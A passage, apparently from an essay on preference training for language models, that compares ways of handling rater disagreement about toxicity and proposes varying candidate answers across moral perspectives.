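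Keeping disagreements in the training data is a smaller change. Ali and colleagues compared several ways of handling disagreement among raters about toxicity. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, averaging the ratings by 0.229, and taking the majority vote by 0.158. Using only answers on which all raters agreed reduced it by 0.039, but raters disagreed about roughly 85% of answers, so that model probably had far less training data.

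This remedy requires several raters for each comparison, whereas Ouyang and colleagues usually paid for one. On a fixed budget, using five raters per comparison would cut the number of comparisons to a fifth. A company could limit the cost by using extra raters only for prompts about family, religion, sex, politics and other topics where moral outlooks are likely to differ.

Varying the candidate answers would cost even less. Ali and colleagues instructed their model to answer some prompts from a Republican perspective and others with a focus on empathy or equality. Developers could do the same with loyalty, authority and purity, as long as the answers were equally clear and helpful. If the loyalty-based answer to the woman's question were a caricature, even raters who agreed with it would have good reason to choose the other one.
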